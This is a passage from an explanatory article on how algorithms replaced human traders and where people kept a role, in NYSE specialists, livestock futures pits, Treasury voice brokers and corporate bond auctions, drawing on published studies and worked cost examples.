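# Where human judgment kept an edge after algorithms dominated financial markets

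## What did algorithms take over in financial markets, and what would count as a human edge?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when, where or how to place orders, with little or no human action on each one. People once traded stocks, futures, currencies and bonds mainly by voice, on exchange floors or over the telephone. Over about three decades, programs took over most of that work. People still arrange many large or unusual trades by telephone, choose companies for investment funds, negotiate private deals and watch over the programs.

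The European Union's legal definition of algorithmic trading covers systems in which a program determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order, according to a 2020 consultation paper from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. It excludes software that only routes orders to an exchange, and software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided the trader then carries out the trade by hand. Electronic trading is a wider term. A fund manager who clicks on a dealer's price on a screen is trading electronically but not algorithmically. Many published figures count only the electronic share.

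### How a trade happens

Most exchanges now run an electronic order book for each asset, a live list of offers to buy and sell it. A trader willing to wait posts a limit order with a price and a quantity. The exchange's computer ranks these orders by price and then, usually, by time of arrival. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which the computer fills at once against the best limit orders on the other side.

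The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best price at which one can buy and the best price at which one can sell. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. The trading firm Virtu (2026) put the median spread in March 2026 at 7.7 basis points for the large companies in the S&P 500 index and 25.5 for the smaller ones in the Russell 2000, excluding the first and last half hour of the trading day. Narrow spreads are one sign of liquidity, the ease of trading quickly without moving the price.

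The spread matters less to a large trader than what lies behind it. Suppose the best bid for a share is $49.98 and the best offer is $50.02, which puts the midpoint at $50.00 and the spread at 8 basis points. A pension fund wants 20,000 shares immediately, and the book holds these offers:

| Offer price | Shares on offer | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| $50.02 | 2,000 | $100,040 |
| $50.05 | 3,000 | $150,150 |
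| $50.10 | 5,000 | $250,500 |
| $50.20 | 10,000 | $502,000 |

The order uses up all four lines and costs $1,002,690. At the midpoint the shares would have cost $1,000,000, so the fund pays $2,690 extra, or 26.9 basis points. For 2,000 shares it would have paid 4 basis points extra. The other 22.9 basis points come from the size of the order, and traders call this cost market impact.

An execution algorithm cuts the order into small pieces to avoid that cost. If new sellers kept arriving at $50.02, the whole purchase would cost 4 basis points. But buying this way would take time, and meanwhile the price might rise for other reasons, or rival traders might spot the pattern and buy first.

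The fund could instead go to a dealer, a firm that buys and sells for its own account so that customers can trade at once. If the dealer quotes $50.08 a share for the whole lot, the fund pays 16 basis points, and the dealer has to find the shares and bears the risk that their price rises first.

A broker, by contrast, never owns the shares, but telephones investors who might want to sell and earns a commission for finding one. If a seller accepted $50.03 and the commission were two cents a share, the cost would be 10 basis points. That is the cheapest certain price in this example, but the search may fail, and with each call another investor learns that there is a big buyer.

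In the traditional bond market described in *Hanging up the phone* (Bank for International Settlements, 2016), customers called one or more dealers for a price, and dealers traded with each other anonymously through voice brokers. Electronic platforms let customers replace these calls with a request for quote, a message asking several dealers at once for a price on a specific trade. By 2016, dealers' programs often answered these requests automatically, while most customers still traded manually on screen.

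### When each market changed

The automation of stock trading began early and took decades. Nasdaq, which US securities dealers formed in 1971, posted bids and offers on an electronic bulletin board, according to Global Trading's *Fintech at 50*, but dealers still closed trades by telephone. By the late 1970s all the regional US exchanges traded electronically, but they still matched prices set in New York. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes a 1982 demonstration of the electronic system Instinet. Bill Lupien, a market veteran, was showing it to the chairman of the brokerage E.F. Hutton and told him to telephone an order to his own trading desk. Lupien finished his purchase and sale on the screen in seconds, while the chairman waited minutes for his desk to call back.

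The New York Stock Exchange was much slower to automate. In December 2000 it introduced Direct+, which automatically matched orders of up to 1,099 shares. Direct+ handled about a tenth of the exchange's trades, according to The Global Treasurer's *Evolution of Stock Exchange Trading Systems* (2005). In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that algorithms accounted for about 70% of US stock trading.

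Automated stock trading now extends beyond the continuous order book, so the order book's decline is not evidence that people are getting the work back. Continuous order-book trading on the EU's regulated exchanges fell from 35% of share turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025, according to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026). Closing auctions, rapid batch auctions and firms that fill customers' orders from their own account gained the market share that the order book lost.

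Futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, moved to screens more through new exchanges than old ones. The earliest electronic futures exchange, INTEX, opened in Bermuda in October 1984, traded 142 gold contracts on its first day and never did better. A group of New Zealand wool traders had more success in 1985, having chosen screens partly because they could not agree which city should have the exchange. According to *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (Gorham, 2011), the decisive contest was over futures on German government bonds. London's trading floor dominated that contract when a small German exchange began offering it on screens in 1990. London kept about two-thirds of the business for several years, but had almost none by the end of 1998.

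The best official count of who trades futures comes from *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), which used transaction records from the Chicago exchange group CME for the two years to October 2018. Programs accounted for 84.4% of volume in currency futures, 73.7% in stock-index futures, 71.2% in interest-rate futures and 55.5% in agricultural futures, and about 70% of all volume on the exchange. Most of the rest came from people entering orders by hand on a screen. In interest-rate futures, trading pits and block trades (privately negotiated trades large enough to move the price if shown openly) together made up only 3.5%. People had a larger share of more complicated trades. Programs did 77% of plain buying and selling in the main S&P 500 future, but only 32% of the trades that paired one contract with another.

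The move to electronic trading has stalled in currency markets, which have no central exchange. Electronic trading had a 59% share in April 2025, virtually unchanged from the survey three years earlier, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). Customers used voice trading to trade large amounts without moving the price and to agree currency derivatives on customized terms. Even so, the share of trades agreed by voice directly between the two parties fell three percentage points to 25%, according to The Full FX's *A More Electronic FX Market?*.

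Government bond trading began moving to electronic platforms in the late 1990s, with EuroMTS in Europe in 1998 and eSpeed and BrokerTec in the US in 1999. The electronic share of US Treasury trading volume fell four percentage points to 55% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Coalition Greenwich in The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025*. The amount traded electronically still rose by 8%, but voice trading grew faster because customers did more package trades that combine bonds with swaps or futures. By May 2026, Coalition Greenwich found, 59% of trading between dealers and their customers was electronic, four points more than a year before. Corporate bonds came last, with the electronic share of the safer, investment-grade kind reaching a record 54% in September 2026, by Coalition Greenwich's count.

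### Four kinds of work

These percentages measure how orders reach the market and give little information about who decided to buy. A fund manager may study a company for months, choose to own it, and hand the order to an algorithm, and that trade counts as algorithmic. Institutional stock traders sent nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms in early 2026, according to Coalition Greenwich, well below the IMF's 70% for the whole US stock market. The two figures are compatible because the IMF's also includes firms whose programs trade all day for the firms' own accounts. Haynes and Roberts found a similar division in futures, where automated traders often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while people trading by hand held theirs much longer.

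Trading can be split into four tasks. Matching means bringing a buyer and a seller together at a price. Forecasting value means judging what an asset will turn out to be worth. Negotiation means settling terms that neither party has fixed in advance, with each deciding how much to reveal. Supervision means setting limits on the machines, noticing when one goes wrong and stopping it. Order books automated matching in the busiest markets, and the timeline above mostly covers that task, so the other three need separate evidence.

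The tasks differ partly because they use different kinds of information. Hard information, such as a bond's interest rate, maturity, or last trade price, can be recorded as numbers without losing anything. Soft information depends on its context and on the person who gathered it. For example, a dealer may sense from a client's tone that an insurer will have to sell before the end of the quarter. Traders call such knowledge market color. If the dealer typed "insurer may sell" into a database, most of its value would be lost because a colleague could not tell how far to trust it.

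A task that depends on soft information today may depend on hard information once somebody finds a way to measure it. Only a human reader could once judge a company's annual report, for example, but programs now turn its wording into scores. In 2024, the IMF described investment firms feeding the output of language models into their existing forecasting systems.

### Three meanings of an edge

The claim that people "kept an edge" may mean that they perform better than algorithms, that they contribute to a joint effort with them, or only that they still have the job.

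People have a performance edge if they do a task better than the best available machine, or equally well at lower cost. The evidence has to come from comparable trades and account for wages and trades that were never completed. If telephone trades cost 20 basis points on average and screen trades cost 5, people may be worse at trading, or they may be getting the more difficult trades. The currency and Treasury figures suggest that difficult trades often go to people.

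The words "best available" matter too. In 2005 the New York Mercantile Exchange, the home of US crude oil futures, had a weak electronic system and was still opening trading floors abroad. The floor may have looked good compared with that system. In February 2006 a rival listed a copy of the oil contract on a solid electronic platform, and within a few months it had 30% of the market, Gorham writes.

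Added value is a weaker claim than a performance edge, and often a more useful one. A person adds value when the person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, even if the machine would beat the person. Suppose an algorithm fills a $50 million order at a cost of 12 basis points, a trader working alone fills it at 15, and the algorithm guided by the trader fills it at 10. The trader has no performance edge but has saved 2 basis points, or $10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the trader's time costs. Measuring added value requires machine-only results for similar orders, which firms seldom have once people are involved in every order.

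A protected position is a task that people keep because of rules, exclusive access or habit, whether or not they do it better than machines. Human supervision of AI-based strategies may be an example. Most of the market participants the IMF interviewed in 2024 wanted a human in the loop of any such strategy, and their reasons included regulation and legal liability as well as risk control. Liability is a reason to employ a supervisor even if the supervisor never catches a mistake. A position was protected if customers leave as soon as the rule or privilege is removed, even though the machines have not improved.

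The survival of a human role doesn't by itself show which of these is true. Direct+ had a small share of New York's trades while a rule barred it from larger orders. INTEX failed for several reasons, including delays and a poor choice of first product, but Gorham gives most weight to pressure from the floor exchanges, which hinted that brokerage firms dealing with INTEX could lose their best booths in Chicago. London's floor kept its German bond futures for years, although the screens were cheaper and more transparent, because traders go where other traders already are. A task can also stay with people through comparative advantage, when a machine would do it better but is more valuable doing something else.

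Losing a task to machines also proves less than it seems to about whether people had an edge. The German exchange won with screen trading, but it also cut its fees, gave foreign members free terminals and was owned by banks that sent it their own trades.

To separate such causes, economists often use difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a group that some event affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. Suppose a regulator allows electronic trading in one bond market and leaves a similar market alone. Average trading costs in the first fall from 30 basis points to 22, and in the second from 28 to 25. The estimated effect is

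(22 − 30) − (25 − 28) = −5 basis points.

A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full drop of 8 to the screens, although costs were falling by 3 anyway. The method assumes that costs in both markets would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. Researchers can check whether costs in the two markets moved together in earlier months, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the rule. The assumption fails if the regulator picked the first market because its costs were already dropping, or if dealers moved their best staff to the second.

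The estimate's meaning also depends on what changed. Letting machines into a market that a rule had reserved for people tests whether the rule was protecting those people. Removing the people while the machines carry on as before tests whether the people added value, and any rise in costs relative to an unchanged market measures how much they added.

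## Which trading jobs did people lose first, and why?

Programs took over matching buyers with sellers before most other trading work, and the first people they replaced worked on exchange floors and at the stock desks of large banks.

In the early 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still assigned each stock to one trader, the specialist, who ran the market in it from a post on the floor. Specialists held auctions, matched incoming orders, and bought or sold for their own firms when there were too few buyers or sellers. Floor brokers carried customers' orders from post to post. A broker with 30,000 shares to buy might stand at the post for much of the day and buy a few at a time to avoid pushing up the price.

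Specialists also managed information. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) describes a broker who came to a specialist's post in 2003 with a large order to buy. He mentioned the order before handing it over, and the specialist let him know that many other buyers were already waiting, so he could come back at a better time. Traders called this "giving looks". It let specialists share information about market conditions without exposing the customers whose orders they already held.

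In a futures pit, traders stood in a ring on the exchange floor and shouted or signaled their prices. Some filled customers' orders. Others, known as locals, traded for their own accounts and, like dealers, were typically ready to buy or sell.

Software could easily do much of this work. It could rank orders, post the best price, match trades and report them, and an execution algorithm could buy a few shares at a time as the floor broker did. It was much harder to write a rule for how much to tell a broker about other people's orders.

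### Automatic quotes in New York, 2003

The NYSE automated its clerks' typing before it automated the specialists' trading. Clerks at the specialists' posts typed all day and barely kept up with quotes, matches and trade reports. The exchange also wanted specialists to post an additional quote for large trades, typically of at least 15,000 shares. To free up time for this, it let software post the best bid and offer whenever the order book changed. Specialists could still post quotes by hand and still executed most trades manually.

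Six active, large-company stocks got automatic quotes on January 29, 2003. More than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest on May 27. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used this staggered schedule to compare stocks that already had automatic quotes with stocks still waiting for them on the same day, which removed the effect of anything that moved the whole market. The sample covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003.

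Researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages (new orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to trading volume. Message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50% as automatic quotes were introduced, far more than people could plausibly have added by hand.

In the largest fifth of stocks, the quoted half-spread, the distance from the midpoint to the best price, narrowed by 0.50 basis points, or nearly a tenth. The effective half-spread, which uses the prices of actual trades, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, or about a twentieth. The two smallest fifths showed no reliable change. Programs may have been of little use in small stocks, but a change there would also have been hard to detect, because most small stocks switched on the last date and left few others to compare them with.

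Hendershott and colleagues argue that more accurate records alone would have made effective spreads look wider after automatic quotes began, yet spreads narrowed. When someone offers shares at a lower price and the clerk has not yet posted it, the recorded midpoint is too high, so a purchase at the new price looks cheaper than it was. Automatic quotes reduced that delay. One weakness of the study is that the roll-out order was not random. The exchange started with active stocks, and among those mostly with ones whose specialists were open to new technology.

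The gain came from a fall in adverse selection, the loss a trader suffers when someone better informed trades against their out-of-date price. If stock-index futures suddenly rise, a program offering IBM shares can cancel its offer and post a higher one before anybody buys at the old price, which a person is usually too slow to do.

Customers received only part of the gain. In the larger stocks, the traders who posted the quotes earned more per trade than before, while the specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell. The likely winners were firms that already had good programs and faced few rivals, because new programs take time to build. The project was meant to provide a quote for large trades, but customers could usually negotiate a better price for a block away from the floor. The exchange abandoned that quote in July 2005 and kept the automatic quotes.

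### The Hybrid reform of 2006–07

Specialists were still in charge of most trades after the NYSE automated its quotes. By 2005 an average trade on the exchange took 14 seconds, according to the SEC Historical Society, while its electronic competitors needed a second or less. A new federal rule, Regulation NMS, also put pressure on the exchange, because it protected a market's best quotes from being bypassed only if customers could trade on them automatically. Dan Labovitz recalled in Markets Media that the exchange's managers saw no way for clerks to type 20 keystrokes a second. He added that someone buying 100 shares at the advertised price gained nothing from an auction.

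The exchange responded with the Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Until then, customers had to request automatic execution through Direct+, which took only small orders. Hybrid raised the size limit to one million shares and made automatic execution the default. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports that the time to execute a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one.

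The earlier draft, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (2007), compares 500 NYSE stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar size and price, over the month before and the month after each NYSE stock switched to the Hybrid Market. The specialists' share of NYSE volume fell from 6.8% to 4.5%, and the floor brokers' share from 8.5% to 6.7%. Floor traders had handled more than half of the exchange's volume at the start of 1999, so Hybrid sped up a decline that was already under way.

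This time automation made trading more expensive. Relative to the Nasdaq stocks, effective spreads rose by about 10% in all but the smallest fifth of stocks, which showed no clear change. For the largest stocks they rose by 0.43 basis points, or 16%. A customer who pays half the spread on a $1 million trade would have paid about $20 more. The increase was still there several months later.

Hendershott and Moulton attributed the higher costs to the loss of human traders. Floor traders dealt with each other every day, so anyone who exploited private information could expect worse treatment next time. Before Hybrid, trades among floor traders moved prices less than trades between electronic orders did. Afterwards they moved prices more, which suggests cooperation had weakened. But these trades were under 2% of volume, and spreads also widened on trades between electronic orders alone.

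The reform changed several things at once, so the whole increase in costs can't be treated as the value the floor had added. Faster execution may have raised costs by itself, because it helps an informed trader trade on an outdated quote before its owner can change it. That would also explain why the 2003 and 2006 steps toward automation had opposite effects, since the first mainly helped traders update the prices they post and the second mainly helped others trade on those prices. The published version of the study attributes the wider spreads to adverse selection. It also reports that prices contained less noise after the reform, although the draft had reported more short-term volatility.

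### The livestock pits, 2015

CME announced in February 2015 that it would close most of its futures pits by July. Pit trading had fallen to 1% of CME's futures volume, according to Dairy Herd Management's *CME's Futures Pits Closure*. Peterson, writing for the University of Illinois's farmdoc daily (2015), argued that the pits could not have competed even with zero fees, because spreads were narrower in electronic trading. But the pits still had about 10% of the volume in cattle and hog futures, from customers who could have traded electronically at any time.

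Gousgounis and Onur (2023), in *The End of an Era*, studied what happened to those customers, using regulatory records of every trade between June 2014 and June 2016. In live cattle, about 1,100 customer accounts used the pit at least once before it closed, while almost 24,000 traded only on the screen. The pit users averaged 56 contracts a day, against 12 for the others, and sent 34% of their volume through the pit.

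Pit users were more likely to send an order to the pit if it was large, if many locals were present, or if electronic orders had been slow to fill in the previous hour. On a screen, a customer with a large order has to split it up and wait, or else pay for its market impact. In the pit, a crowd of locals could take the whole order immediately, and customers paid more on average for this than they would have on the screen.

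Gousgounis and Onur estimated the effect of the closure using difference-in-differences, with customers who had never used the pits as the comparison group. The table shows how pit users' results changed relative to that group from before the announcement to after the closure.

| | Live cattle | Lean hogs | Feeder cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fill an electronic order | 89 seconds shorter | 47 seconds shorter | 117 seconds shorter |
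| Cost of an electronic order | 0.5 basis points higher | 1 basis point higher | little change |
| Cost per contract, pit and screen together | 0.4 basis points lower | 0.5 basis points lower | no clear change |

The second and third rows measure different groups of trades, so they don't contradict each other. Suppose a customer trades 70 non-urgent contracts on the screen at a cost of 0.2 basis points each and 30 urgent ones in the pit at 1.7, for an overall average of 0.65. The pit then closes, and the urgent contracts move to the screen, where they cost 1.2. The customer's average cost on the screen rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because it now includes the urgent contracts, even though no contract costs more than before. The overall average falls from 0.65 to 0.5.

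The urgent orders also explain the first row. A customer in a hurry accepts the price on offer instead of waiting for a better one, so the average electronic order fills sooner. In live cattle, 79 seconds of the 89-second drop in fill time came between the announcement and the closure, when customers were moving their orders out of the pit.

The overall saving of about half a basis point, or less than $2 a contract, was large compared with the pit's average half-spread of 1.64 basis points in live cattle and 1.85 in lean hogs. But part of it may have come from customers no longer making some urgent trades. If ten of the thirty urgent contracts in the example disappeared, the customer's average cost would fall further, to 0.42 basis points, even though the customer had lost trades worth paying for. This seems to have happened, since by the study's counts pit users' monthly volume fell by about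 a fifth in live cattle and two-fifths in lean hogs after the closure, while the volume of customers who had never used the pits hardly changed. Some of the missing traders may have opened new accounts, which the data could not link to the old ones.

So the locals had no edge on price. They may have had one on speed and certainty for large orders, but the evidence is indirect. The records don't show when customers submitted their pit orders, so nobody can compare the pit's speed with the screen's. Until December 2014, a CME rule also helped the pits by basing the daily settlement price, which determines each trader's gains and losses for the day, on pit trades alone. When CME ended the rule, customers sent fewer orders to the pit.

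Few locals seem to have taken their skills to electronic trading. In an earlier study, *The effect of pit closure on futures trading* (2018), Gousgounis and Onur found no evidence that locals made the move, though some remained in the options pits, which stayed open.

### Goldman Sachs and its 600 traders

The best-known figure about lost trading jobs comes from one Goldman Sachs desk in New York, which bought and sold US shares on the orders of large clients. The desk had 600 traders at its peak in 2000 and two by 2017. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported the figure from a talk at Harvard that January by Marty Chavez, then the bank's deputy chief financial officer.

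The same article reported that 200 computer engineers supported the programs that had taken over the work. If all 200 count as replacements, the desk shrank by about two-thirds instead of almost disappearing. The true change could be larger or smaller, because the article doesn't say how many engineers the desk had in 2000. It also doesn't say how many of the 600 moved to other jobs in the bank. Goldman employed about 9,000 engineers, a third of its staff.

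The figure also covers only one kind of trading and leaves out stock derivatives, sales staff and offices outside New York. eFinancialCareers (2020) reported that Goldman had five engineers for every salesperson in electronic stock trading, and that it was cutting staff in its stock business, including a derivatives salesperson in London. Automation had therefore not removed all of these jobs before 2020. Across the industry, electronic trades brought in only about 45% of the revenue from trading shares in 2017, according to the research firm Coalition.

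Chavez's other figures help explain why banks automated. Goldman had consistently found that one engineer could replace four currency traders. Average pay for stock sales, trading and research staff at the 12 largest investment banks was $500,000 a year, so a program was worth building if it traded about as well as a person at a lower cost.

### What made the work easy to automate

The trading jobs lost first involved standard products with public prices. Every ordinary share in a company is the same as every other, and a futures exchange fixes the quantity, quality and delivery date of each contract. An order therefore needs little more than a price and a number of shares or contracts, which a computer can match without asking anyone. MIT Technology Review noted that algorithms first replaced traders where the price was easy to establish from the market, and reached currencies and corporate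 debt later.

People could lose even complicated trades to computers once an exchange had standardized them. In a calendar spread, a trader buys a contract for one delivery month and sells the same contract for another. Customers were less likely to send these trades to the pit than simple ones, probably because CME's computer matched both halves automatically. Gousgounis and Onur had thought that people might be useful for calendar spreads.

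The jobs people lost first also tended to involve frequent trading. An algorithm is expensive to develop and cheap to run, so it pays off soonest where it can make many trades. This fits the results from 2003, when automatic quotes improved trading in large stocks but had no measurable effect in small ones. It also fits what happened in the trading pits, where customers were more likely to use people for lean hog and feeder cattle contracts with distant delivery dates, which traded less often.

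Finally, the work gave quick feedback. When a program buys 500 shares, it can record within seconds whether the order has filled, and within minutes whether the price has moved against it. Its developers can compare thousands of such results and change its rules. Automatic quotes sped up this feedback because programs no longer had to wait for a clerk to post the new price. By contrast, a specialist who told a broker too much about a customer's order might not find out for months that the customer had stopped trusting him.

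These cases can't show which feature mattered most, because the busiest markets usually had all three. The features also don't fully explain the timing. The NYSE's clerks were struggling with the volume of orders years before Hybrid, but the floor kept control of larger orders until faster rivals and a federal rule forced the exchange to change.

Low trading volume did not protect the pits either. Feeder cattle futures traded the least of the three livestock contracts, and their pit had the fewest locals, with four to six on a typical day against more than 20 in each of the others. When a market has neither the crowd a pit needs nor the steady flow of orders an order book needs, a customer has to rely on someone who will search for a counterparty or buy the asset and hold it.

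## Why did thinly traded bonds stay with human brokers, and how much of that has lasted?

The US government bond market is a good test of what such a searcher is worth. The Treasury sells new notes on a regular schedule, and traders call the newest note of each maturity "on the run". When the Treasury auctions a replacement, the older note goes "off the run" and trading in it falls by more than 90%, although the government's promise to pay is unchanged.

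*Automation versus Intermediation* (Barclay, Hendershott and Kotz, 2006) compared which brokers dealers chose before and after notes went off the run. Electronic brokers had 81% of the business in on-the-run notes but only 12% in off-the-run notes. Voice brokers, who take orders by telephone, had the rest.

### Treasury notes before and after the change

Dealers often hold more or less of a note than they want. They correct this by trading with each other, almost always through a broker, and by 2001 they could choose between electronic and voice brokers. Both kinds displayed orders on dealers' screens. The main difference was that dealers used a keyboard to enter and accept orders in an electronic broker's order book, but had to telephone a voice broker, which charged a higher commission.

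A July 2004 draft by Barclay and colleagues, also titled *Automation versus Intermediation*, uses clearing records of nearly all trades between the clearing house's members from January 2001 to November 2002. Dealers traded $88.4 billion a day in two-, five- and ten-year notes, and the newest notes accounted for $74.6 billion of that. About 59 older notes made up the remaining $13.8 billion.

When 33 notes went off the run in that period, the electronic brokers' share fell to about 10% the same day and stayed there. The pattern was similar for all three maturities.

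| Maturity | Electronic share, on the run | Electronic share, off the run |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 75.2% | 9.9% |
| Five years | 83.5% | 8.5% |
| Ten years | 84.5% | 8.9% |

In stock markets, people might keep the business in rarely traded shares because they may be better at finding a buyer or seller, and they may also be better at protecting themselves from customers with private information about a company, as New York's floor traders may have been before the Hybrid reform. Earlier research had not separated these two reasons, because shares in small companies tend to trade rarely and also leave more room for private information.

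The second reason mostly does not apply to Treasury notes. Everybody knows what the government has promised to pay, and the sale of a new note gives no new information about the payments on the old one. The auction dates are also public, so the drop in trading of the old note is not a response to news. If dealers change brokers on the day of an auction, it is probably because counterparties have become harder to find.

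Barclay and colleagues also checked other explanations. Neither price swings nor important economic announcements, which came on about a third of the days, had much effect on the choice of broker. Voice brokers did get more of the large trades. After allowing for all of this and for the day's trading volume, the electronic share was still 40 to 55 percentage points lower for off-the-run notes. The researchers also tested whether old notes attracted different dealers who preferred the telephone. They analyzed more than seven million trades, allowing for each dealer's general preference between the two kinds of broker, and the result hardly changed, which suggests that the same dealers were switching.

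Evidence from two related markets, where trading falls less sharply, supports the explanation. Dealers use notes as collateral for short-term loans, called repos. When a note went off the run, its repo volume declined over several weeks, and the electronic share of repos also fell gradually, from about 40% to about 25%. In Treasury bills, which mature within a year, trading fell by about 75%, compared with more than 90% in notes, and electronic brokers lost less of their share.

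The 40 to 55 points are in addition to the smaller, separately estimated effect of lower daily volume. So electronic brokers lost more business in the older notes than the fall in volume alone would predict. One possible reason is that dealers go where they expect to find other dealers, as traders in German bond futures did when they stayed on London's floor. Voice brokers may therefore have held part of their share because dealers were already using them.

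The clearing records also contained no bid and offer prices, so the researchers could not measure whether voice brokers found better deals. They observed only that dealers with access to both services paid more to trade by telephone. Dealers are professionals who make this choice many times a day, so this is fairly strong evidence that they got something for the extra money. It doesn't show how much they gained, and the comparison covers only the electronic systems of 2001 and 2002.

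### What a broker learned from a telephone call

Dealers probably paid human brokers for market color, the informal knowledge of who wants to buy or sell, and how much. In an example from the 2004 draft, a dealer who wants to buy a large amount of a note does not show the full order, because others would raise their prices. The dealer telephones a voice broker and orders part of it, and the broker asks whether there is more to come. The dealer may admit that there is, without giving a figure.

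The dealer tells the broker this only because they do business regularly. The dealer trusts the broker to pass the information on only to someone with a large amount to sell, and a broker who told everyone would soon stop getting it. The broker also has to judge what the dealer's answer means, which is easier after years of hearing that dealer's hints. New York's stock specialists shared information with floor brokers in much the same way.

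Electronic brokers tried to copy this service. Their systems could automatically replace an order after somebody filled it, signal that more was available, or let two dealers negotiate a large trade on the screen. These features existed during the study, but dealers still did most of their trading in older notes by telephone. Barclay and colleagues concluded that dealers told voice brokers things they could not or would not put into an electronic system.

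The trading records don't include conversations, so the evidence for this is indirect. The average voice trade was about $22 million, compared with $10 million for electronic trades. A dealer who was mostly buying or mostly selling a note on a given day was more likely to use a voice broker, as one would expect if that dealer needed help finding the other side. Dealers who traded a note heavily that day were more likely to use the electronic systems. The researchers argue that these dealers were already watching the market closely and had less need to pay for a broker's knowledge.

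### Why the telephone is worth more in a thin market

The 2004 draft also includes a mathematical model of the choice. Each trader wants to buy or sell one unit and would gain an amount u from doing so. In each round of searching, the trader finds a match with probability α, pays a commission c and leaves. Otherwise the trader waits for the next round. Because waiting is costly, the model multiplies the trader's gain by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each round of searching. The expected gain from searching, V, is

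V = δ[α(u − c) + (1 − α)V],

and solving for V gives

V = δα(u − c) / [1 − δ(1 − α)].

The voice broker has a higher chance of finding a match, αᵥ, and a higher commission, cᵥ. The electronic broker has a lower chance, αₑ, and a lower commission, cₑ. Traders who gain little from the trade use the cheaper electronic broker. Those who gain more than a cutoff, u*, telephone:

u* = (αᵥcᵥ − αₑcₑ) / (αᵥ − αₑ) + δαₑαᵥ(cᵥ − cₑ) / [(1 − δ)(αᵥ − αₑ)].

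The size of the market affects δ. When there are many traders, each round of searching is quick, so traders lose little by waiting and δ is close to 1. The second part of the formula then becomes very large, and hardly anyone gains enough to justify a call. Suppose the chance of a match is 0.3 electronically and 0.6 by voice, and the commissions are $100 and $200. If δ is 0.99, only traders who gain more than $6,240 should call. If δ is 0.8, the cutoff falls to $540.

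In a simplified example where a trader has a chance α of finding a match in each round, the trader waits 1/α rounds on average.

| | Chance of a match, electronic | Chance of a match, voice | Average rounds, electronic | Average rounds, voice | Rounds saved by voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy market | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Thin market | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

If each round of waiting costs a dealer $100, the voice broker saves the dealer about $6 in the busy market and $667 in the thin one, so an extra commission of $250 would be worth paying only in the thin market. The broker's skill improves the chance of a match in both markets, but in the busy one the dealer would almost certainly have found a match anyway.

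The model assumes that voice brokers are better at finding matches, so it can't show that they are. It shows only that such an advantage would matter most in thin markets, which fits the clearing records. The chance of a match may also depend on how many other traders use the same broker, in which case the market could settle on either service simply because everyone expects everyone else to use it. The researchers removed this ambiguity by assuming that each trader is slightly unsure of what the others will do, a standard technique in game theory, and again found that electronic brokers win busy markets and voice brokers win thin ones.

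Barclay and colleagues found that people still had an important role in notes that traded hundreds of millions of dollars a day, but that automation dominated when the same notes traded ten times as much. They therefore expected the human role to keep shrinking if trading volumes kept growing.

### Which corporate bonds moved to electronic auctions

Trading in corporate bonds was harder to automate than trading in Treasury notes. One large company may have dozens of bonds with different maturities and interest rates, and most of them seldom trade. In the 16 months to April 2011, customers and dealers made about 1.8 million trades in more than 4,000 investment-grade bonds, an average of little more than one trade per bond per day. Few traders will leave firm offers in an order book for such a bond, because the offers would go out of date and better-informed traders could take them.

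The request for quote avoids this problem because nobody has to post a price until a customer asks for one. On MarketAxess, a trading platform founded in 2000, each request is a small sealed-bid auction. The customer chooses a bond, an amount, a group of dealers and a time limit. The dealers usually know who the customer is and how many rivals they face, but they can't see each other's prices. When time runs out, the customer can accept the best price or walk away.

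In *Click or Call?*, Hendershott and Madhavan (2015) asked which trades suited these auctions and which still went to a dealer by telephone. Their 2012 draft used records of all the trades in those 16 months, including about 191,000 on MarketAxess. The bonds in the auctions tended to be newer, less risky and from larger issues. Trade size mattered even more. The half-spread in the table is half the gap between the average prices at which customers bought and sold the same bond on the same day.

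| Size of trade | Share of trades on MarketAxess | Half-spread on MarketAxess (basis points) | Half-spread elsewhere (basis points) | Auctions that no dealer answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 6.5% | 14.4 | 70.6 | 5.9% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 26.1% | 8.5 | 32.4 | 7.7% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 21.9% | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.8% |
| $5 million or more | 3.6% | 2.8 | 6.4 | 15.1% |

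The auctions attracted easier trades, which helps make them look cheaper at every size. After adjusting for each bond's age, maturity and issue size, Hendershott and Madhavan found that the auctions still saved about 28 basis points on trades of $100,000 to $1 million and about 7 on trades of $1 million to $5 million, but they found no reliable difference on the largest trades. The 2.8 basis points in the last row is based on only 16 cases in which customers both bought and sold the same bond in that size on the same day.

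Most of the saving came from competition between dealers. When only a few answered, customers paid 20 to 35 basis points. When more than ten answered, the average cost was around zero, because some dealers wanted to get rid of the bond or needed to buy it.

An auction also has a cost. It saves the customer a series of calls, but it tells about two dozen dealers that somebody wants to trade. This hardly matters for a small order. For a large one, a dealer who loses the auction may trade ahead of the customer, and if nobody answers, the customer must start telephoning after the news is out. Hendershott and Madhavan put this into a formula, in which the customer should telephone if

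q × s + (1 − q) × (a − d) > 0.

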